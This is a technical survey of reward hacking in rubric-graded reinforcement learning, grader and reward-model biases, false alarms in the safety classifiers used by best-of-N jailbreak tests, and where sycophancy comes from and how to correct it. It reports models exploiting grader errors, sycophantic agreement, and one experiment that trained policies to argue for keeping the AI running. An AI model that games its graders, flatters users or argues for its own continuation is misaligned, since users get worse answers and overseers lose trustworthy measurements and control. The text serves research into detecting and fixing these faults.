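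In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with such scores. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then re-marked the model's responses using the same rubrics. By the panel's majority verdict, the grader GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria on the untrained model's responses. The stronger GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited about 5% in each subject.

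Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the grader credited but had not credited at the previous check. The table shows the share of these that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, most of the newly credited criteria were errors by the panel's standard. Exploitation may not explain all of the rise in this share, because when real improvement slows, random changes in the grader's marks make up more of the new credits. Results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, are better evidence that quality suffered. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with GPT-OSS-120B it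 kept improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and grouped the descriptions:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some of them.
- In 35%, the grader credited something that the response implied or left out.
- In 29%, the response contained a related but different claim, or only touched on the topic.

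The mix was almost the same for both graders, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors. An examiner can turn each group into a test. For example, they can delete one of two required elements from a good response and check whether the grader still credits the criterion.

Even a grader that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse responses. On the medical questions with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model's response for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same panel preferred the untrained model's for 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

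About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including particular content, and under 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content, so the model could score well by adding more. Whether its longer answers were worse depends partly on how much a reader values brevity, and language models supplied both sets of judgements. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a more basic gap in rubrics written by language models, which can omit criteria essential to the request and so give a poor response full marks. An examiner who checks only whether the grader marks each listed criterion correctly will miss this. Finding it requires a reference judgement of the whole response.

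### When a second judge's score falls

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the divergence while training Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 both marked responses to questions from a different source than the training questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell more than 21 points from its peak.

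Claude may be a stricter grader, so the size of the gap at any one time means little. Yang and colleagues rely instead on the two curves moving in opposite directions. If one judge always scored 20 points lower, its curve would still rise with the other, so constant strictness cannot explain a fall. Scores could fall if a judge became stricter as the responses changed, for example because it gave lower scores to a style that the model adopted during training. Having people grade a sample of early and late responses would help to rule this out.

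Repeating the comparison during training matters because the damage came late. Claude scored the model higher at its best checkpoint than at the start, so a single test at that checkpoint would have missed the later decline.

*Rubric Dropout* shows a previously unknown weakness appearing under optimisation pressure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plants known biases in a grader, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold text in reward models. The experimenters then know which biases they can expect a policy to exploit, and can check whether a detection method finds them.

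Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of setting up LLM graders on expert-marked essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. Giving the grader one complete rubric worked best, and splitting the rubric into smaller criteria consistently did worse. Dev and colleagues advise developers to compare a grader with experts before using it. Developers who also plan to use the grader to train a model or select its outputs need to repeat the comparison on the outputs the grader scores highest, because the most accurate design on a fixed set of responses may not be the hardest to exploit.

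### False alarms in safety classifiers

In tests of a chatbot's safeguards, an attack sends harmful requests in altered forms and a classifier decides whether any response is harmful. One such attack, itself called best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 random alterations of each request, and the tester counts a success if the classifier flags even one response.

If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N harmless responses is 1 − 0.99^N. That is 10% for N = 10, 63% for N = 100, and almost 100% for N = 1,000. The attack can therefore appear to succeed against a chatbot that refuses every time.

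For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses from four models under several attacks. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the classifier. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the classifier's precision for that attack, which is the share of flagged responses that people also judged harmful.

The correction is approximate because precision varies between requests. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. With a precision of 30% and independent errors, five flagged responses would include at least one harmful response 83% of the time. But if the chatbot always refuses a particular request, every flagged response to it is a false alarm, however many the tester collects, so people still have to read some of the flagged responses.

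The researchers conclude that safety classifiers perform little better than chance in such tests. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, three of the four classifiers were right 51 to 59% of the time. However, the study included only responses that another classifier had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. The same classifiers may therefore do much better on ordinary responses.

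One classifier was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when all the others were wrong. The classifiers' errors were correlated, as those of LLM judges are, so a panel of similar classifiers can agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

### A procedure for probing a grader

An examiner can combine these lessons in a test run before anyone relies on the grader's scores. The quantities below suit a first test of a grader for questions with checkable answers.

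1. Fix the whole grader, including the model version, the instructions, the pass mark and the code that reads its replies. Make sure that a missing or unreadable reply counts as an error and not as a default score.
2. Choose 200 prompts that nobody used to tune the grader. One of Wahi's judges matched the reference exactly on 80% of the 15 items used for tuning but on only 52% of the full set of 54.
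3. Draw 64 outputs per prompt from the model whose work the grader will mark. Record the log-odds if they are available, or grade tied outputs repeatedly.
4. Check a few hundred random outputs against the reference. This gives the grader's ordinary false-positive rate and its AUC.
5. For each prompt, find the highest-scoring output among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples, and check these winners against the reference too. That takes at most 800 checks, and fewer when the same output wins more than once. Human checkers should not know which outputs won or what the grader said.
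6. Add outputs that should never pass, such as an empty reply, a solution cut off halfway, and a correct solution with one number changed.

The main result is the share of accepted winners that the reference rejects, plotted against N. If this share rises with N, the grader's errors are concentrated among the outputs it scores highest. With 200 accepted winners and an error share of 10%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4 percentage points. Even if the reference rejects none of the 200, the true share could be as high as 1.5%.

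With an answer key, the examiner can also measure how the false-positive rate grows when the model keeps trying. If the grader accepts A of the W wrong outputs for a prompt, a random set of n wrong outputs contains at least one accepted output with probability

1 − C(W−A, n) / C(W, n)

With 40 wrong outputs, of which the grader accepts 4, this is 10% for n = 1, 36% for n = 4 and 88% for n = 16. The examiner has to calculate it for each prompt before averaging, because the same overall rate can come from errors spread evenly across prompts or concentrated in a few. The table compares two invented graders that both accept 10% of wrong outputs overall. The first accepts 10% on every prompt, while the second accepts half on one prompt in five and none on the others.

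| Wrong outputs tried | Errors on every prompt | Errors on one prompt in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% |
| 16 | 81% | 20% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 20% |

With many attempts, the first grader is unsafe to use on any prompt. The second fails on certain prompts, and the examiner should find out what they have in common. In both cases, the examiner should then read the wrong outputs that the grader accepted, identify what they share, and use counterfactual pairs to test whether that feature leads the grader to accept them.

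A grader meant for training needs a further test, because training can produce outputs that 64 samples from the original model would not include. The examiner can train a small policy against the grader and check wrong answers every ten steps. In Wang's experiments, the fooled fraction typically passed 0.3 within 50 steps in every cell, and within 35 steps in ten of the twelve. A short run can thus expose a weak grader before a developer starts a long one.

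## When the probe misleads

An examiner who follows every step correctly can still report that the scorer rewards a feature when it does not, or miss a feature that it does reward. False reports often come from correlations in the base policy's outputs. If a feature appears mostly in the better outputs, selecting for quality also makes the feature more common, even when the scorer ignores it.

### A feature that rises with quality

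Suppose a scorer gives every good answer one score and every bad answer a lower one, and responds to nothing else. Half of the base policy's answers are good. An opening summary appears in 50% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, so its base rate is 30%. Best-of-N returns a bad answer only when all N candidates are bad, which happens with probability 0.5^N. The summary's rate among winners is therefore

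50% − 40% × 0.5^N

This gives 40% at N = 2 and approaches 50% as N grows. But the score stays the same if the examiner adds a summary to an answer, or deletes one, without changing the answer's quality.

The table compares this scorer with two others. One adds a bonus for a summary and the other subtracts a penalty, both too small to change the order of a good and a bad answer.

| N | Small penalty | No effect | Small bonus |
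|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 40% | 48.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 47.5% | 70.5% |
| 8 | 10% | 49.8% | 90% |
| 16 | 1% | 50% | 99% |

At N = 2, summaries become slightly more common even with the scorer that penalises them. By N = 16 the three scorers are easy to tell apart, but only because all good answers in the example are equally good. If quality varied and nearly all of the very best answers had a summary, the scorer that ignores summaries would also push the summary rate towards 100%. So the shape of the curve can't show that the scorer rewards the feature.

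Comparing average scores has the same weakness, however much data the examiner has. For example, if negative texts contain more typing errors than positive ones, a reward model can seem to respond to sentiment when it does not (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024, *RATE*).

Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem, and the double rewrite in *RATE* removes the effect of the rewriter's general polish from the result. Reber and colleagues prove that their method gives the right average effect if two conditions hold: the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and they add to the feature's effect on the score without changing it. A rewriter that corrects spelling in both directions meets the first condition, but one that adds exclamation marks only when it makes a text more positive violates it.

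The direction of the edit also matters, because removing a feature from outputs that have it can have a different effect from adding it to outputs that lack it. To find out why the selected outputs won, the examiner should remove the feature from them. Adding it to other outputs is a better guide to what would happen if a trained model began using the feature everywhere.

### Four reward models and the word "AI"

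Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a base policy that ties a feature to quality. They collected prompts containing the phrase "can you" and had GPT-4.1-mini write two kinds of response. One was accurate and safe, and used the word "AI" in every sentence after the first. The other told the user to do something harmful and left the word out. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B to write both kinds about equally often. In a test, 42% of its responses to prompts with the phrase contained "AI", compared with 12% for other prompts.

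They ran best-of-N on this policy with four public reward models that had not trained on its outputs. They also tested each reward model on matched pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both responses in each pair with similar content, but used "AI" often in only one. The last two columns of the table give the average score with the keyword minus the average without it.

| Reward model | Keyword version wins | Difference in matched pairs | Difference in sampled responses |
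|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 24% | −4.5 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 14% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 13% | −1.6 | +6.5 |
| QRM | 30% | −0.4 | +1.0 |

In the matched pairs, all four reward models usually scored the keyword version lower. But with each model, the keyword became more common among the winners as N grew.

The two tests disagree because only the matched pairs keep the content roughly the same while the keyword changes. Among the policy's own responses, those without the keyword also tend to contain harmful advice. For the Skywork model, adding the keyword lowers the score by about 4.5 points, but the policy's responses with it still score 31 points higher than those without it, so their other differences must add about 36 points. An examiner who looked only at the best-of-N curve would report that the reward models prefer the keyword, when they penalise it.

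Neither measurement is exact. A response forced to mention "AI" repeatedly may read badly, so part of the penalty may be for clumsy writing. The averages for sampled responses also combine scores from different prompts, although reward model scores are comparable only within a prompt. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't explain why the keyword spread.

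Hahm and colleagues also tested SARM as the scorer with two other base policies, which they fine-tuned on ordinary conversations without tying the keyword to quality. As N rose from 4 to 16, the keyword's rate among SARM's selections fell from 15.6% to 13.4% with one model and from 17.6% to 14.8% with the other, whereas it had risen with the original base policy.

A rising curve can also reflect a real preference. The researchers trained their own reward model on comparisons between the first policy's responses. It scored the keyword version higher in 77% of matched pairs, and when it selected the best of 16 responses, the keyword's rate rose from 20% to 60%. The matched pairs distinguish this reward model from the four public ones, but the direction of the curves does not.

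Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a strong link arises in ordinary training. They also trained a reward model on outputs from a policy whose keyword responses were only slightly better than its other responses. The keyword's rate still rose from 11% to 33% by N = 16. It did not rise when the two kinds of response were about equally good.

They also propose a warning sign. If a base policy writes two distinct kinds of response to a prompt, its internal representations of those responses may form two clusters, one with higher scores. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered policy and two for an ordinary one. But more than half of the flagged prompts did not contain "can you", so a flag is only a reason to read the responses.

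### Whether the scorer is at fault

The four public reward models made the word "AI" more common in the policy's responses without overrating it. They were right to prefer an accurate answer that keeps mentioning "AI" to an instruction to do something harmful. People made similar choices when Hahm and colleagues showed them four of the policy's responses to each of about 1,000 prompts. In 36% of cases, the response they chose as best contained "AI" and the one they chose as worst did not. The reverse happened in 1.3%.

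The answer is less clear when the feature does harm. The researchers trained other policies whose better responses promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, claimed that women are superior to men, or argued for keeping the AI running. Best-of-N selection, using reward models trained on those policies' outputs, made all nine features they tried more common. Suppose a scorer's makers want it to penalise hidden advertising heavily, but it deducts only a tenth of a point. Adding an advertisement lowers the score, so a simple edit test shows no preference for advertising. The scorer still overrates answers with advertisements because the deduction is too small.

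An examiner can test whether a scorer penalises advertising enough by pairing an answer that contains an advertisement with one that leaves out both the advertisement and a useful fact. If people choose the answer without the advertisement and the scorer rates the other higher, the scorer penalises advertising too little relative to the omission. Repeating the test with larger and smaller omissions shows how far the scorer's trade-off differs from people's.

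For each winner with the feature, the examiner should also check whether the pool contains answers without it that the reference rates equally highly. If, among equally rated answers, those with the feature win more often than expected from their share of the group, the scorer probably favours the feature or something that accompanies it. If the pool contains no good answer without the feature, the fault lies with the base policy. An operator still has to fix it, because users will receive the advertisements, but changing the scorer would only make it select worse answers.

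### Outputs the base policy does not write

Missed preferences are harder to notice because nothing in the results looks wrong. Best-of-N usually misses a preference for a feature that the base policy almost never or almost always produces.

Using several base policies helps because different models have different habits. It also guards against false reports, since a feature that correlates with quality in one model's outputs may not do so in another's. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a suitable set-up, in which one Mistral-7B reward model selects from the outputs of a Qwen model and a Llama model at N = 16, 64 and 256. The examiner should run the selection separately for each model. If the examiner pools the outputs, the stronger model will win more often, and all of its habits will look like preferences of the scorer.

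Agreement between base policies is still not conclusive, because they may have learned the same habits from similar training data. If every available model writes headings mainly in its most thorough answers, headings will rise with all of them, even if the reward model rewards only thoroughness. Disagreement isn't conclusive either, because a feature might rise with only one base policy if the reward model favours it as part of that policy's style. Responses from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models are common in public preference data, so a reward model may have learned to reward their style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models favour particular language models' styles by checking whether a response's score correlates with how much more likely the response is under one model than under a baseline taken across several.

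Instructions can produce features that a base policy rarely writes unprompted. They can also break the link between a feature and quality if the examiner tosses a coin before each sample and asks for the feature only on heads. In the example with opening summaries, about half of the good answers and half of the bad ones would then have a summary. A scorer that responds only to quality would leave the rate of summaries at 50% for every N.

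The scorer must see only the original prompt. Otherwise, it might reward the model for following the instruction. The instruction can also change the quality of the response, for example if the model writes a poor summary or leaves out something else to make room for it. Comparing the reference's ratings of the two groups would reveal such a change. The method works only for features the examiner has thought of.

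### Prompts outside the sample

Some preferences may appear only with certain kinds of prompt. *Diff Mining* (2026) reproduces 52 reward model biases that Marks and colleagues used in an auditing exercise. They include preferences for colour words in Spanish answers, compliments to the user in Chinese answers, and centuries written as ordinals. These biases were invented for the exercise, not found in real scorers, but they illustrate how narrow a preference could be.

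Suppose 1% of a test's prompts call for an answer in Spanish, and selection raises the share of Spanish answers containing a colour word from 10% to 60%. If the share stays at 10% in other languages, the overall rate rises only to 10.5%. The examiner would not notice this rise in a test of 500 prompts, where the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, but it would be obvious in a test of 200 Spanish prompts.

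Dividing prompts by topic and language reveals such preferences, but the number of tests grows quickly. Testing 20 topics in 10 languages, with 200 prompts for each combination and 32 samples per prompt, requires 1.28 million scores. These tests could still miss a preference that depends on something else, such as the user's age or a word in the question. The examiner can start with the kinds of prompt that the scorer will receive most often and those where a mistake would do the most harm.

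### Faults shared with the reference

The examiner can also miss a preference that is obvious in the winners if the reference shares it. Using people as the reference does not necessarily solve this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people favour long responses and sycophantic ones when judging. In one set of crowdsourced judgements, controlling for length substantially changed the ranking of the models.

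Besides choosing a more independent reference, the examiner can list every feature that becomes more common when outputs are optimised against the scorer, including those the reference also favours, and ask people whether each should matter. Someone who prefers a padded answer when comparing two long texts may still say that padding should earn nothing. The examiner can then test the scorer with padding that is easy to confirm adds no content. This does not help with features that nobody recognises, or with those that people defend when asked but would reject if they knew more.

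### From selection to training

Developers want to know whether training a model on the scorer would produce what the probe finds. Shapira and colleagues derived parallel formulas for selection and training, which give some reason to expect that it would. In experiments by Hahm and colleagues, best-of-16 selection raised the keyword's rate to 60%, and reinforcement learning against the same reward model raised it to 100%.

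How much the keyword's rate changes depends heavily on the model being trained. The researchers also trained two models that did not tie the keyword to quality, using reward models that had learned from the altered policy's data. By the checkpoint with the best responses, the keyword's rate had risen from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. The reward models' preference for the keyword still affected training, but much less than it did with the altered policy.

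Selection and training can also shift a behaviour in opposite directions, as in the experiments on Claude 2, where one form of sycophancy fell under best-of-N but rose in reinforcement learning. Best-of-N draws every candidate from the same unchanged model, while training changes the model's output distribution at each step, so the scorer may then rank outputs that the original model would hardly ever have written.

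*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the size of this difference for models that write code to draw pictures. An early checkpoint would have needed between a million and 100 million samples to match checkpoints from later in training. These numbers are extrapolations, and an earlier study of mathematics put the figure at only 100 to 1,000. A best-of-64 test that finds nothing therefore can't rule out a fault that appears during long training.

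### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) questions whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy in chatbots. The study examined three open model families whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. One of these stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses before preference training begins.

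The three benchmarks measure different behaviours. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez benchmark counts how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as reassuring users or accepting their assumptions.

| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | After preference training |
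|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

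Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On Perez and ELEPHANT, most of the rise had happened by the end of fine-tuning. But on SycEval, the fine-tuned models were less sycophantic than the pretrained ones in all three families. And on Perez, an intermediate stage had already raised SmolLM3's score to 96.1% before fine-tuning lowered it.

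These results describe the models' behaviour, not what a scorer would prefer. Yang and colleagues did not test a reward model, and the three families were trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A scorer can also favour sycophancy without making an already sycophantic model much more so. By the covariance formula, the change in a feature's rate is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the base rate. SmolLM3's base rate on Perez is 91.8%, so this factor is only 30% of its value at a base rate of 50%.

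This can't explain the results on SycEval, where the rates after fine-tuning were between 50% and 61%, which left plenty of room to rise. Preference training lowered two of those three rates, which is better evidence that it did not generally encourage models to abandon correct answers.

The comparison data may still favour sycophancy. Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's activations that separates agreement with a user's opinion from disagreement. In all three families, preferred responses lay further in the sycophantic direction on average than rejected ones, so a reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to reward sycophancy. However, the measure is rough. Some of the highest-scoring fine-tuning data were maths problems about people such as "Mr. Johnson", and the researchers note that high-scoring texts often contain cheerful words.

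The three models are small, and other models wrote much of their fine-tuning data. Some of those other models had already been through preference training, so scorers may have influenced the examples that the three models learned to imitate.

To predict the effect of a planned training run, an examiner should therefore run best-of-N on the checkpoint where that run will start. The three open families could be used to test such predictions. Someone could train a reward model on Tülu 3's comparisons, use it to select from the fine-tuned checkpoint's outputs on all three benchmarks, and check whether the changes match those from preference training: a fall on SycEval, a rise on Perez and almost no change on ELEPHANT.

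## Where an unintended preference comes from, and how it is removed

An unintended preference in a reward model can come from the raters' choices, the responses they happened to compare, or the pretrained language model it was built on, and the fix depends on the source. If the raters share the preference, collecting more of their choices will only reinforce it. If a feature just happened to be common in the better responses, extra examples can break the correlation. If the preference came from the pretrained model, it may not appear in the comparison data at all.

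An examiner can begin by showing people counterfactual pairs, in which the two responses differ only in the feature being tested. If people choose the version with the feature about as often as the reward model does, the raters probably share the preference. If people reject the feature in these pairs but favoured responses with it in the training data, something else in those responses probably led people to choose them.

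### Comparing people, data and reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made both measurements for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o make counterfactual pairs of answers to 100 questions, using the double rewrite from *RATE*. Three crowd-workers judged each pair, except the vagueness pairs, which three of the researchers judged.

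The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models, all trained on a public collection of comparisons from Skywork. On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs.

Some of this conflict comes from noise in the human votes. The published agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs, excluding ties and three-way splits. Comparing how often people and reward models chose the version with the feature is more informative. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%, so they must conflict on at least 26% of the pairs in a way that noise around a shared preference would not produce.

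Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 comparisons from the training data. The first column of figures covers comparisons in which only one response had the feature.

| Feature | Annotators chose it, training data | People chose it, edited pairs | Reward models chose it, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | About 90% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |

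People liked structure in both settings, and the reward models matched them. This preference comes from the raters, and is a fault only if the developers want the reward model to ignore layout. The result for structure is hard to check because the paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure.

The reward models seem to overrate jargon because of an accidental correlation in the training data. Annotators chose jargon slightly more than half the time in that data, perhaps because technical words accompanied real expertise, but people rejected it in four out of five edited pairs. The two groups of raters were different, which may explain part of the change. The reward models choose jargon less than half the time, but still far more often than people do.

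The preference for length is harder to trace. Human choices had about the same correlation with length in the training data as in the edited pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version. The preference therefore probably did not come from a surplus of long responses among those people preferred.

The pretrained model is another possible source of an unintended preference. An examiner can test for this by training reward models on the same comparisons but from different pretrained models, or by removing the feature from the comparisons. The baseline that Zhang and colleagues trained without bold text or lists still chose the bold version in 57.5% of 200 pairs, slightly more than chance would usually produce. This is only weak evidence that the preference came from the pretrained model, and it could also have spread from other formatting in the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested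 four reward models built on two families of pretrained models, Gemma and Llama, but their main results average over all four and so don't separate the families.

### When raters favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out how biased raters must be before a reward model favours agreement with a user's mistake. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair the base policy's agreeing responses with its correcting ones. P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing response in a pair. The raters' bias is

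B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, the logarithm for each pair equals the difference between the two responses' scores. B is then the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. Light optimisation therefore makes agreement more common when B is above zero and less common when B is below zero.

Counting votes can misidentify which kind of reply has the higher average score. Suppose one agreeing reply competes with ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing reply to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth correction, which is excellent, to the agreeing reply 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the votes, but B is −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average score.

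Real choices rarely fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the score gap is still at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for these pairs, and δ is a limit such that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an error of 0.02 and a limit of 0.1, B must exceed 0.22 to guarantee that the reward model favours agreement. That corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing response about 56% of the time.

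Agreement with the user received higher average scores on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts in experiments where the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. Challenges produced slightly more of these gaps, and the rates were similar across benchmarks and reward models. Because the experiments measured scores and not raters' votes, they show that the gaps are common but not that raters caused them.

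Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. They have not tested this, but a developer could do so by having prompt writers and other raters label the same pairs of responses. If the prompt writers favour agreement more, using independent raters should help. It would not help much if everyone prefers supportive answers.

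Shapira and colleagues suggest that their analysis supports replacing human feedback with explicit rules or model judgements. Results from Bharadwaj and colleagues are a reason for caution. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85% of edited pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. These judges are no longer current, but a developer who had replaced human raters with them would have made the problem worse.

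### A penalty for agreement

When the raters can't be changed, a developer can correct the score. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from every response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from raising the rate of agreement is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here β is the strength of optimisation, as in the covariance theorem for training, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones.

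Suppose the base policy agrees 40% of the time. Half of its agreeing responses score 0 and half score 4, while all corrections score 2, so both kinds of response average 2. Light training, at β = 0.1, would raise agreement only to 40.5%, and a penalty of 0.2 would prevent the rise. Heavier training, at β = 1, would raise agreement to 71%, and preventing that would take a penalty of 1.3. A developer who sets the penalty for a light training run therefore has to recalculate it for a heavier one.

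The penalty lowers the reward of all agreeing responses to a prompt by the same amount, so their ranking relative to each other doesn't change. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one that uncorrected training would produce. But the penalty leaves existing sycophancy in place, including any that arose before preference training, as Yang and colleagues found in open models.

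The method also needs a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief. The detector is another scorer, so the model can learn to exploit its mistakes, for instance by endorsing the belief through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty on a language model, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

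### Counterfactual examples

When an unintended preference comes from an accidental correlation in the training data, the remedy is to train on new comparisons. Bharadwaj et al. searched the Skywork data for pairs in which neither response had a given feature, then had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response. They trained the reward model further on these edited pairs, with the original preferred response still marked as better. He et al. used the same method for the features that *RewardExplainer* found.

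Each repair used 500 to 1,000 such pairs, and some also used 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Feature | How often the models choose it | Conflict with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
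| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, conflict may have grown, although the intervals for both changes include zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models chose structure as often as people did and sycophancy somewhat less often. The added pairs always reduce how much a reward model rewards the feature, so a developer should use them only after a comparison with people shows that the model rewards it too much.

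The added pairs also contain a new accidental correlation, because the response that GPT-4o rewrote always loses. A reward model could learn to mark down GPT-4o's phrasing in general. The test pairs would not reveal this, since GPT-4o rewrote both versions. Adding pairs in which the rewritten response wins would remove the correlation.

### Editing the reward head

Two other repairs do not change how the reward model is trained. *BiasReducer* changes only the model's last layer, the reward head. This layer multiplies each number in the model's internal representation of a response by a weight and adds up the results. The method works whether a preference came from raters, data or the pretrained model.

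The method starts with seven chosen attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The researchers train a small network on the differences between the representations of preferred and rejected responses, so that a separate output tracks each attribute. They use word counts and similar measurements to teach the network what to track, and for most attributes they use rewritten responses to teach it which direction means more of the attribute. Another output absorbs changes common to all the rewrites.

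The next step finds the direction C in which the representation tends to move as the attribute increases. If w is the list of weights in the reward head, the edited weights are

w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. At λ = 1, the edited score no longer correlates with the measured attribute on the data used to find C. Smaller values remove part of the correlation, and larger ones reverse it.

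For each attribute, the researchers try twelve values of λ up to 2 and keep the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than two percentage points. This limits the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much the attribute should affect the scores. If the labels in those comparisons favour long answers, the limit also preserves some of the preference for length.

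For a new set of responses, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then combines up to four edits. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models, alongside the accuracy of the better of two methods that train the reward model further.

| Benchmark | Original | Further training | Edited head |
|---|---|---|---|
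| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is the least informative, because a scorer that always chose the shorter response would get 100%. The benchmark contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting. Testing on pairs in which the longer response is better would show whether the edit had overcorrected.

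The researchers also ran best-of-N with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B, using the same candidates for both. At N = 256, the edit reduced the share of winners that Claude Sonnet 5 judged needlessly wordy from 65% to 59% for a Qwen model and from 74% to 62% for a Llama model. Quality ratings barely changed. After reinforcement learning against the original reward model, 8 and 11 of 100 test responses from the two models were sycophantic, compared with 4 and 3 after training against the edited one. These counts are too small to estimate the size of the effect.

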